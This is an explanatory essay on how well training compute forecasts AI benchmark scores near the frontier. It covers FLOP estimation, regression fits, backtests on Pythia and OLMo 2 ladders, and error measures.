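# Does training compute predict AI capabilities less well near the frontier?

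## Training compute, benchmarks and forecasts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since about 2010, developers have increased the compute used to train notable models by a factor of four or five a year, and the models have become far more capable. Researchers use this pattern to predict how well a future model will do on standard tests from an estimate of its training compute. The forecasts people most want are for the frontier, meaning the largest and newest models at a given time, where researchers have to extrapolate beyond existing models. It is an open question whether the method works as well there as it does for mid-sized models, and the answer affects company plans and some laws.

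### Counting the operations

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would complete 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

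For a language model there is a short formula. Such a model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens the model processes in training, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × T.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that this takes about twice as many operations, or four, because the computer has to trace the error back to both the parameters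 and the inputs of each layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the formula in this form, ignoring some small terms such as the extra computation for long passages of text, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses it.

Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the calculation. DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 21 billion active parameters and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

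Many developers keep N and T secret. Outsiders can then estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, puts that fraction at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. The two methods agree fairly well when both can be used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared them for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The error grows when less information is available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a fivefold range.

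Charts of training compute almost always use a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. This keeps smaller models readable. On a linear axis with Llama 3.1-405B 38 centimetres from zero, DeepSeek-V2 and everything smaller would crowd into the first centimetre. Scores also tend to rise by similar amounts each time compute multiplies, so a curve that would flatten quickly on a linear axis looks closer to a straight line on a logarithmic one. However, the straight line hides how fast the cost rises. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 7 million dollars and a run of 10^26 about 70 million. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, each of those equal gains costs ten times as much as the last.

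### Where the compute goes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Most of the model's knowledge of language and the world comes from this stage.

Post-training covers everything after that. Developers show the model examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers so that it produces more like them. In older methods, the reward came from human preferences and post-training took little compute. Erben and colleagues guess that fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on example answers took around 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. According to a joint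 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, pre-training still made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. It therefore made little difference whether forecasters counted post-training.

Reasoning training is a newer form of post-training in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and learns to work at length before it answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts three compute costs: a forward pass while the model writes its attempts, another while a fixed reference copy of the model processes the same text, and the usual six operations per parameter for learning. At two operations per parameter for each forward pass, the total is about ten operations per parameter for each token the model writes.

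Inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer questions, does not count as training compute. It still affects benchmark scores, because a reasoning model often gets more questions right when it uses more computation on each one. One model can therefore get different scores even though its training compute is fixed.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and a score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Two benchmarks matter here. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems. The model must supply its own answer, so guessing scores close to zero.

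Benchmark scores depend partly on how the test is run. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, prompts models on GPQA to think step by step and end with a line giving one letter. A model that picks the right option but formats the last line incorrectly can lose the mark. Scores also vary by chance, because most models give somewhat different answers from one run to the next. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, scored 51 per cent on GPQA Diamond with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Developers choose the conditions for the scores they publish, so Epoch AI has also compared their self-reported GPQA Diamond results with its standardised runs.

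A high benchmark score can also overstate a model's ability, because test questions can end up in the training data and the model may be recalling answers. Real-world work is messier than benchmark tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a persistent gap between benchmark results and usefulness in practice. Forecasters sometimes merge many benchmarks into one capability index (Epoch AI's covers 59), but the simplest forecasts use a single test.

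### A forecast in three steps

A forecaster begins by collecting models for which both numbers exist, an estimate of training compute and a score on the benchmark. Then comes the fit. In the simplest case the forecaster draws a straight line through the points, with compute on a logarithmic axis:

score = a + b × log10(compute).

The computer fits the line by choosing a and b, usually to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the actual scores and the line. The slope, b, is the number of benchmark points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. The predicted score for a new model is the line's value at that model's training compute. This is interpolation if the new model's compute is within the range of the old models', and extrapolation if it is beyond that range, where the data don't directly show that the line continues.

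In Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they misread the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the rise was steeper, at about 17 points, and scores varied much more around the trend.

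With a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, doubling the compute should add 3.6 points. A fivefold increase, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as the yearly growth for the most compute-intensive models, should add a little over 8. Epoch AI treats even its most confident compute estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, an error of about 6 points on this line.

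Individual models' scores are more scattered than the slope suggests. Epoch AI publishes a table of scores with the fit, covering models up to late 2024. In it, GPT-4 scores 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-V2, released almost a year later with about a twentieth of the compute, scores 42 per cent. On MATH Level 5, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 58 per cent and Meta's Llama 3-70B scores 22 per cent, although their training compute was almost identical, at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The five months between their releases probably explain part of that gap, since Denain notes that newer models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute.

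In the same table, the slope depends heavily on the small models. Twenty models have both a compute estimate and a GPQA Diamond score. A least-squares line through all twenty rises about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to Denain's figure, but a line through only the fourteen at or above 10^24 FLOP rises about 4. Fourteen scattered points are too few to settle the slope, and Denain's chart includes later models that the table lacks, so the 4-point slope may not conflict with Denain's figure. Still, much of the apparent trend comes from scores rising above chance among the smaller models, which matters least for forecasting the next large model.

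Extending the line from Llama 3.1-405B's 51 per cent, at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, implies that a score of 87 per cent would take about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 scored 87 per cent in July 2025. The largest training runs at that time had probably passed 10^26 FLOP but were nowhere near 10^28. Grok 4 had undergone heavy reasoning training, unlike most of the models used to fit the line.

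### Who relies on the forecasts

Developers use curves like these to plan large training runs. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to decide how much data and compute to use for the large one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives two quite different estimates for a model of one trillion parameters. One fitting method gives an optimum of 26.5 trillion tokens and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and another gives 94 trillion tokens and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 3.5 times as much of each. These formulas predict loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token and varies more regularly than benchmark scores do.

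Forecasters outside the companies combine the curves with trends in spending and chip supply. Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models for this kind of work, according to its overview page, *AI scaling*. When a developer discloses nothing about a model's compute, the institute sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. It warns that these estimates must be excluded from any study of how compute relates to scores, because they already assume a relation between the two.

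Regulators use compute because a developer can estimate it before training, from the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas benchmarks require a model to test. Heim and Koessler stress this advantage and add that a cloud company can check the figure afterwards without seeing the model's design. Large runs cost so much that companies plan them closely. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer will typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts whether a model will cross a given threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission uses the same reasoning in its 2025 guidelines, which say that training a large model "takes considerable planning" (quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*), so a provider can tell in advance that it will reach the threshold.

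## What "worse near the frontier" can mean

A company or regulator that knows a model's training compute in advance still has to infer the model's capabilities from it. Many people suspect that this inference becomes less reliable near the frontier. That suspicion is hard to check as stated, because researchers use "frontier" for several different groups of models and a forecast can be unreliable in more than one way.

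### Which frontier

Sometimes the frontier means the models with the most training compute. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may have used more compute, but their developers rarely publish enough information to estimate the amount.

Others use "frontier" to mean the models with the highest scores. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Grok 4 never did. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 146.9, slightly below the 147.1 of OpenAI's o3, which came out three months earlier. OpenAI's small o4-mini scores 146.4, and Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, at most a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article, notes that Grok 4 had more pre-training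 data than any model before it, but evaluators did not rate it much above the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The frontier can also mean the newest releases, which on 4 December 2026 included M4 from the Chinese company MiniMax. According to the Chinese news report *MiniMax M4上线* (凤凰网科技, 2026), M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which about 66 billion are active for each token. By the 6 × N × T formula, it would need roughly 1,260 trillion tokens of pre-training to match Grok 4's compute, about 80 times what Llama 3.1-405B processed. M4 is therefore very unlikely to be the model trained with the most compute.

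Even researchers who define the frontier by training compute use different cutoffs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release, while another Epoch AI analysis uses the top five. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) includes every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run, and its median forecast is 14 to 16 such models in the coming years.

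*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as on the frontier if no earlier model has a higher score or, on a chart of scores against compute, if no model trained with less compute does. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is on the frontier if it outscores every model trained with less, so this frontier is the upper edge of the whole chart. In some other studies, "frontier" means the top of the range of compute studied. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, worry about extrapolating "to the frontier" with Pythia, a family of open research models. The largest Pythia model took about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took more than 20,000 times as much.

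### Larger, or only newer

Even when there are fitted models with both more and less compute than a new model to constrain the curve, a forecast can be unreliable. The new model may come from a recipe (the combination of architecture, data and training methods) that none of the fitted models shares, so the forecaster is interpolating in compute but extrapolating in time. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, because OpenAI had put its effort into post-training. GPT-5's compute was within the range that existing models covered, but its recipe was new.

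The published backtests separate these two kinds of extrapolation to different degrees. Schaeffer and colleagues test models from one family, so their largest model differs from the others in compute but hardly in recipe. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit a curve to models from one period and check it on models from the next, but only where the two periods overlap in compute. This tests extrapolation to later models, but not to more compute. Pimpale and colleagues sort 38 models by release date and predict each later group from the earlier ones. This mixes the two kinds of extrapolation, because later models tend to be both larger and made differently. A good result in one of these tests therefore doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

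### Scatter and bias

If a forecaster uses a curve to predict the scores of four models, and the real scores turn out 6 points higher, 6 lower, 6 higher and 6 lower, the errors are scatter. The curve is right on average, but individual models land on either side of it. If all four real scores are 6 points higher, the error is bias, which usually means that something has changed since the forecaster fitted the curve.

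Forecasts need wider margins when there is more scatter, though scatter largely cancels when the question is about the average of many models. Bias doesn't cancel, and adding more old models to the fit won't remove it, but a forecaster who notices a steady bias can correct for it. If forecasts of frontier models fail because of new methods, real scores should mostly be above the predicted ones.

### Three things to predict

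The easiest prediction is which of two models will score higher. On the GPQA Diamond trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, two models a hundredfold apart should differ by 24 points, and the one trained with more compute will usually score higher. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest run should differ by at most 12 points. Ranking frontier models is therefore harder because their expected scores are closer together, even if the trend fits as well there as elsewhere.

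The score attainable at a given compute is harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues use a capability boundary, the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP they put it at about 54 per cent on MATH Level 5 and 42 per cent on GPQA. They avoid using the single best score because one odd model can set it. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model, scores 48 per cent on MATH Level 5, while the next best version scores 8 per cent. They do not try to establish why, but training on the test questions is an obvious possible explanation. The boundary also depends on which models people have built and submitted, so a better recipe that few developers use yet would not show up in it.

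The score of one particular model is the hardest thing to predict from compute. A formula that uses only compute has to give nearly the same prediction for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, whose scores on MATH Level 5 are 36 points apart. Even a prediction halfway between the two scores would miss each by 18 points. A capability boundary could still hold for both models, since it only has to be above most models' scores.

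### How researchers measure the error

Root mean square error (RMSE), the most familiar measure, is the square root of the average squared miss. If four forecasts miss by 2, 2, 2 and 10 points, the average miss is 4 points but the RMSE is 5.3, because squaring gives the large miss more weight. Papers often put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where an RMSE of 0.08 means 8 percentage points. RMSE doesn't depend on whether a forecast is too high or too low, so the scattered forecasts and the biased ones in the earlier example both have an RMSE of 6.

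Relative error divides the miss by the true value. Schaeffer and colleagues apply it to the negative logarithm of the pass rate, the share of problems a model solves. If a model solves 50 per cent and the forecast was 60, the relative error is 26 per cent. If a model solves 90 per cent and the forecast was 92, it is 21 per cent. A 2-point miss for the stronger model therefore counts almost as heavily as a 10-point miss for the weaker one. As a result, the same forecasts could get worse near the top by this measure but better by RMSE.

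Coverage error is the percentage of new models that score at or below a predicted boundary, minus the percentage that should. Suppose the boundary should have 98 per cent of models at or below it, and 200 new models fall in some band of compute. Four of them should score above the boundary. If fourteen do, only 93 per cent are at or below it, and the coverage error is −5 points. A negative error means that too many new models score above the boundary. Zhang and colleagues calculate the error separately for each band of compute because, they note, a single overall figure can hide where the errors occur and in which direction.

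The measure reflects how many models exceed the boundary, but not by how much. It is also lopsided, because at most 100 per cent of models can be at or below the boundary, so the error can never rise above +2 points, even if the boundary is far too high.

### The argument for degradation

The case that compute predicts less well near the frontier has four premises:

1. The error of a fitted curve grows with distance from the data.
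2. Few models near the top have a known training compute.
3. The best models score close to the ceiling of existing benchmarks, where the curve that fits lower scores stops working.
4. Training methods change, and they change first at the frontier.

Therefore forecasts from compute are less accurate for frontier models than for mid-sized ones.

The first premise has a textbook formula behind it. For a straight line fitted to n models, the typical error in predicting one new model is

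s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / S).

Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, x is the new model's compute on the logarithmic scale, m is the fitted models' average on that scale, and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. If there are twenty fitted models, typically one order of magnitude from their average, and s is 8 points, the formula gives an error of 8.2 points for a new model in the middle of the range and 9.8 points for one three orders of magnitude above the average.

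That is a modest increase, because most of the error is ordinary scatter around the line, which is present at any distance. The uncertainty in the line's position grows much more, from 1.8 points to 5.7. But the formula assumes that the true trend is straight and that the scatter is the same everywhere. If predictions get much worse with distance, probably one of those assumptions fails. In the Pythia backtest, for instance, errors grew once the largest fitted model was more than about two orders of magnitude below the target.

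Only models near the top of the compute range can show whether the curve relating compute to capability bends there. In a list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI compiled in 2025, only two have estimates above 10^26, and one of those is labelled speculative.

Saturation can raise or lower forecast error. A straight line will eventually predict impossible scores above 100 per cent. But if every new model scores between 93 and 97, a forecast of 95 will never be off by more than 2 points. The RMSE then improves at the frontier, even though the forecast is useless for telling models apart.

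Some good evidence supports the fourth premise. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that reasoning models may invalidate the forecasts in their paper. However, one of the first two reasoning models, o1-mini, was small. New methods seem to start at the leading companies, but those companies don't necessarily try them on their largest models first.

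The argument's premises also concern different groups of models. The first two are about the models with the most compute, the third is about those with the highest scores, and the fourth is mainly about the newest. In March 2023, GPT-4 was plausibly all three, and all four premises applied to it. Today they often apply to different models. M4 may well have a new recipe, but we have no reason to think its compute is far outside the range of earlier models. Grok 4 was at the edge in compute but did not have the top score. The conclusion is strongest for a model that leads on all three counts, and anyone who defends it for "frontier models" in general needs to say which premise supports it.

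### The opposite view

Some evidence suggests that scores become more predictable as compute increases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) excludes all training runs that score within 5 points of random guessing, because their results vary more and disturb the fit. Using the remaining runs, the paper predicts the scores of models up to 6.7 times larger to within 3 points on average. On this view, a forecast should be more accurate for the next large model than for a small one, because the large model will score well above the noisy range near chance.

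The uncertainty ranges for the ECI are consistent with this. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 33 to 72 for stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, a small 2023 model from Stability AI. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the interval is 159 to 166.

But these intervals only show how precisely benchmarks measure a model that already exists. Grok 4's interval spans about 3 points, and knowing its capability that precisely would not have helped anyone predict from compute that o4-mini would match it.

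The two views can both be right, because prediction errors could be large for the smallest models, fall in the middle of the range, and rise again for the largest. Evidence that tiny models are hard to predict isn't enough to determine whether the largest models are harder to predict than mid-sized ones.

### A comparison that would decide it

The most direct test uses one forecasting method, one benchmark and one measure of error, and compares the error on mid-sized models with the error on the largest models. Both groups are held out, meaning that the forecaster leaves them out of the fit and uses them only for checking.

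The simplest version of the test favours mid-sized models, because they have fitted models both above and below them, while the largest have them only below. This reflects what forecasters face in practice, but it can't show whether the largest models are hard to predict in themselves or only because predicting them requires extrapolation. To find out, a forecaster can predict both groups using only smaller models. One could fit the models up to 10^23 FLOP, predict those between 10^23 and 10^24, then raise the cut-off tenfold and repeat. If the error rises with each step, the largest models are harder to predict in themselves. If it stays level, extrapolation is equally hard at every scale, and the frontier differs only in that forecasters can't avoid extrapolating there. Comparing models of similar age would also help separate the effect of new training recipes from the effect of size.

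Existing studies each do part of this. Schaeffer and colleagues keep one target and change which smaller models go into the fit, which measures the effect of distance. Zhang and colleagues break their errors down by compute and find the largest errors in some mid-to-high bands, but they exclude any model larger than those in the fit. Pimpale and colleagues report errors both for all models and for frontier models, but use different fits for the two.

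The small number of large models limits any such test. An RMSE calculated from five models is uncertain by roughly 30 per cent. If a method missed mid-sized models by 6 points and the five largest by 8, chance could easily explain the difference. If it missed the five largest by 15 points, all in the same direction, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

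## Predicting a larger model trained with the same recipe

Forecasting is easiest when the recipe is fixed, because the models used to fit the forecast differ from the model being predicted only in size and number of training tokens. With no differences between developers or improvements in method, the remaining error comes mostly from extrapolating in scale. If forecasts fail in this case, they are unlikely to work for a frontier model with a new recipe.

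### The Pythia backtest

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their test on the Pythia family because they knew of no other public family with enough sizes, enough checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and known token counts. They used eight sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight checkpoints each. Together, these checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude of training compute.

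The test problems were 128 random ones from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and 128 from MATH, the collection that includes MATH Level 5. The models had to write out solutions, and each checkpoint attempted each problem at least 16,384 times. The researchers could therefore estimate how often a model solves a problem in one attempt, and also how often it succeeds at least once in 100 or 10,000 attempts. They fitted this formula separately for each number of attempts:

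−log(pass rate) = E0 + C0 × C^(−α).

The left side is zero if the model solves everything and grows as the pass rate falls. It is 0.11 at a pass rate of 90 per cent, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 3.0 at 5 per cent. On the right, C is training compute and E0 is the irreducible error, which would remain with unlimited compute. The second term is the error that compute can remove. C0 sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−α).

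On GSM8K, α is about 0.12 with one attempt, so ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the reducible part. With 10,000 attempts, α is about 0.38, and ten times the compute removes almost 60 per cent. E0, the part that more compute does not remove, falls from about 2 with one attempt to roughly zero with 100. MATH is harder, and E0 is still about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which implies a ceiling of 64 per cent however large the model.

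For the backtest, the researchers chose the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens of training (about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP) as the target. They fitted the formula only to checkpoints below a compute cap, extended the curve to the target and measured the prediction error. Then they raised the cap and did the same again.

With one or 100 attempts per problem, the GSM8K forecasts became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target (about 2 × 10^20 FLOP or more). The relative error then levelled off near 0.1. Fits to smaller checkpoints alone had larger errors and unstable values of E0, C0 and α. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within about 1.5 orders of magnitude of the target, and the relative error levelled off somewhere below 1.

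These errors are relative to −log(pass rate). If the true pass rate is 50 per cent, a relative error of 0.1 means a forecast of about 47 or 54 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the same error means a forecast of about 3.7 or 6.7 per cent. The result for 10,000 attempts looks much worse than it is, because the larger models solve nearly every GSM8K problem with that many attempts and relative error exaggerates small misses near 100 per cent. For example, if the true rate is 98 per cent, a forecast of 96 per cent has a relative error of about 1.

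The backtest has two weaknesses as a guide to forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet. Once the cap is high enough, the fit includes earlier checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model itself, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The backtest also predicts only one model, so its error of 0.1 could be unusually small or large by chance.

### Compute, or parameters and tokens

Developers can split the same compute in different ways. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens and a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion both take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, but they are unlikely to score the same. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also fitted a formula with the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, T, as separate inputs:

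−log(pass rate) = E0 + N0 / N^β + T0 / T^γ.

Here N0, T0, β and γ are fitted constants. This curve fits the full set of checkpoints better than the compute formula does, but it fits the largest checkpoints comparatively badly. In the backtest, its error was slightly lower than the compute formula's with one attempt per problem, but not with more attempts. It also needed checkpoints within about 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target.

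The compute formula is the longer formula for developers who always split their compute between model size and training tokens in the best way. For a fixed amount of compute, N × T is fixed, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. At the best split, shifting a little compute either way brings no gain, which happens when β × N0 / N^β equals γ × T0 / T^γ. Substituting that condition into the longer formula turns its last two terms into a single power of compute, with α = βγ / (β + γ). If β and γ were both 0.6, for example, α would be 0.3.

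Developers who don't split compute well between model size and training tokens will get lower scores than the compute formula predicts. If both exponents are 0.6, a model ten times too large for its compute budget, trained on a tenth of the ideal number of tokens, would score like a well-balanced model with about 8 per cent of the compute. Training compute is a good predictor only if the target model and the models used to fit the formula split their compute about equally well, so keeping the recipe fixed has to include keeping that split roughly constant.

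### Likelihoods of reference solutions

In a third formula, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with the average probability that a model assigns to the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K and MATH problems. On GSM8K, the fitted constants were almost the same whether the fit used only checkpoints five orders of magnitude below the target or all of them. The constants in the compute formula stabilized only when the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target.

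A likely reason is that the probability is measured on the model itself. It already reflects the model's size, data and length of training, so the curve only has to relate two measurements of one model, while the compute formula also has to capture how training turns compute into ability. Very small models are also more informative on this measure, since a model that fails almost every attempt still assigns some probability to the right solution. But the researchers leave the question open. A problem usually has an enormous number of valid solutions, and it isn't obvious why the probability of the one in the answer key should follow the pass rate so closely.

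The steadier constants are less useful for forecasting than they sound, because a forecaster needs the large model's probabilities to use the formula. Getting them requires either training the model first or predicting them from compute, which brings back the original problem. The formula's errors were slightly lower than the other formulas' with few attempts and slightly higher with many. On MATH, the exponent in the probability formula was stable over only about two orders of magnitude, while α in the compute formula was stable over three.

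### Model ladders

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (December 2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tried to make such forecasts with little compute. A ladder is a set of small models trained only to predict a large one. Theirs had 16 models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI with the same architecture and data, one with 7 billion parameters (1.6 × 10^23 FLOP) and one with 13 billion (3.9 × 10^23 FLOP). The ladder took about 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two targets. The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest training run on the ladder, and the larger target about 200 times as much.

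The method uses one formula to predict, from a model's parameters and training tokens, how much probability the model will give to the text of the right answers. An S-shaped curve then converts that probability into a score. The researchers avoided using compute alone because developers now train most models on far more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal number.

They forecast scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, in per cent:

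| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |

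The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. Forecasts for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were within a point both times. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecasts were more than 10 points too low.

On each benchmark, the forecasts for the 7B and 13B models were either both too high or both too low, and a forecaster can correct for this bias. Shifting each 13B forecast by the amount the 7B forecast missed on the same benchmark reduces the average error from 4.2 points to 0.8. The correction requires a trained 7B model, which took over 40 per cent as much compute as the 13B one, but it suggests that the ladder's curves were wrong in a consistent way and that one model near the target was enough to reveal most of the error.

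Here too, errors tended to grow as the predictions reached further beyond the small models. They were larger for the 13B model than for the 7B model on six of the eight benchmarks, though usually by less than a point. When the researchers used only the smallest models in the ladder, which together took 0.1 per cent of the 7B model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 per cent to about 12 per cent, or roughly 6 points.

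These averages make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, on which the small models' scores didn't rise steadily with scale. The paper suggests spotting unpredictable benchmarks in advance by checking how much the largest ladder model's loss fluctuates near the end of its training. Across ten benchmarks, including BoolQ and Winogrande, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error on the 7B model. But most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the correlation in the paper's table is only about 0.33.

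### A law with two constants

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests a shorter formula:

−log(score) = A / C^α.

The formula has only two constants, A and α. It has no E0 because it assumes that unlimited compute would lead to a perfect score. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers, mostly at Apple, first rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and, for the main test, gave each one 20 tokens per parameter, which kept the split of compute between parameters and tokens constant.

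They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of larger runs, up to 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points, or 4.7 per cent of the actual score. The largest error in points was 5.6, on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming benchmark, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13 per cent of the score because the models solved so few problems. Another formula, with six constants, had an average error of 2.5 points.

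The researchers also tried the two-step approach and report average relative errors above 6 per cent, against 2 per cent for their formula. These averages seem to cover only the five multiple-choice benchmarks that use one scoring method. Bhagia and colleagues had already compared the two approaches and preferred two steps, but their one-step version did better on about half of the benchmarks despite having seven constants. I would not read much into either comparison.

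The error was smaller than for the OLMo 2 ladder, but the extrapolation was also much shorter, at most 6.7 times the compute of the fitted models compared with 80 and 200 times for the ladder. The smaller error therefore doesn't show that the shorter formula is better.

The constants also depend on the training data. In the main series, a quarter of the tokens were code or mathematics. The researchers trained a second series only on C4, a collection of general web text. The formula still fitted well on eight general benchmarks, but these models did no better than chance on mathematics and programming.

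The GSM8K results support the same conclusion. For Pythia with one attempt, an E0 of about 2 implies a ceiling of 14 per cent at any amount of compute. The GSM8K errors in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* imply that its held-out models scored near 58 per cent, and some of them used less compute than the largest Pythia model. Differences in prompting and sampling between the two tests are unlikely to explain such a gap. Pythia's ceiling is little guide to GSM8K itself, and applying it to models with better data would produce badly wrong forecasts.

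### From small ladders to the frontier

All of these target models are small. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 460 times as much compute as the largest Pythia model and 26 times as much as the 13B OLMo 2 model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 1,300 times as much as the OLMo 2 model.

If the two-order limit from the Pythia backtest also holds for much larger models, a developer planning a run of 10^25 FLOP would need a ladder that reaches 10^23 FLOP, and a run the size of Grok 4 would need one that reaches 5 × 10^24. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, those top rungs would cost about 70,000 dollars and 3.5 million dollars. Each is 1 per cent of the cost of the full run, so a big company could easily afford it. The public ladders can't establish whether the limit is the same at that scale.

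The best-known evidence from a frontier model is OpenAI's advance forecast for GPT-4, described in its 2023 technical report. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, OpenAI found that −log(pass rate) on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, followed a power law in training compute. It successfully predicted GPT-4's result by extending the curve over about three orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues took the functional form of their own compute formula from that report.

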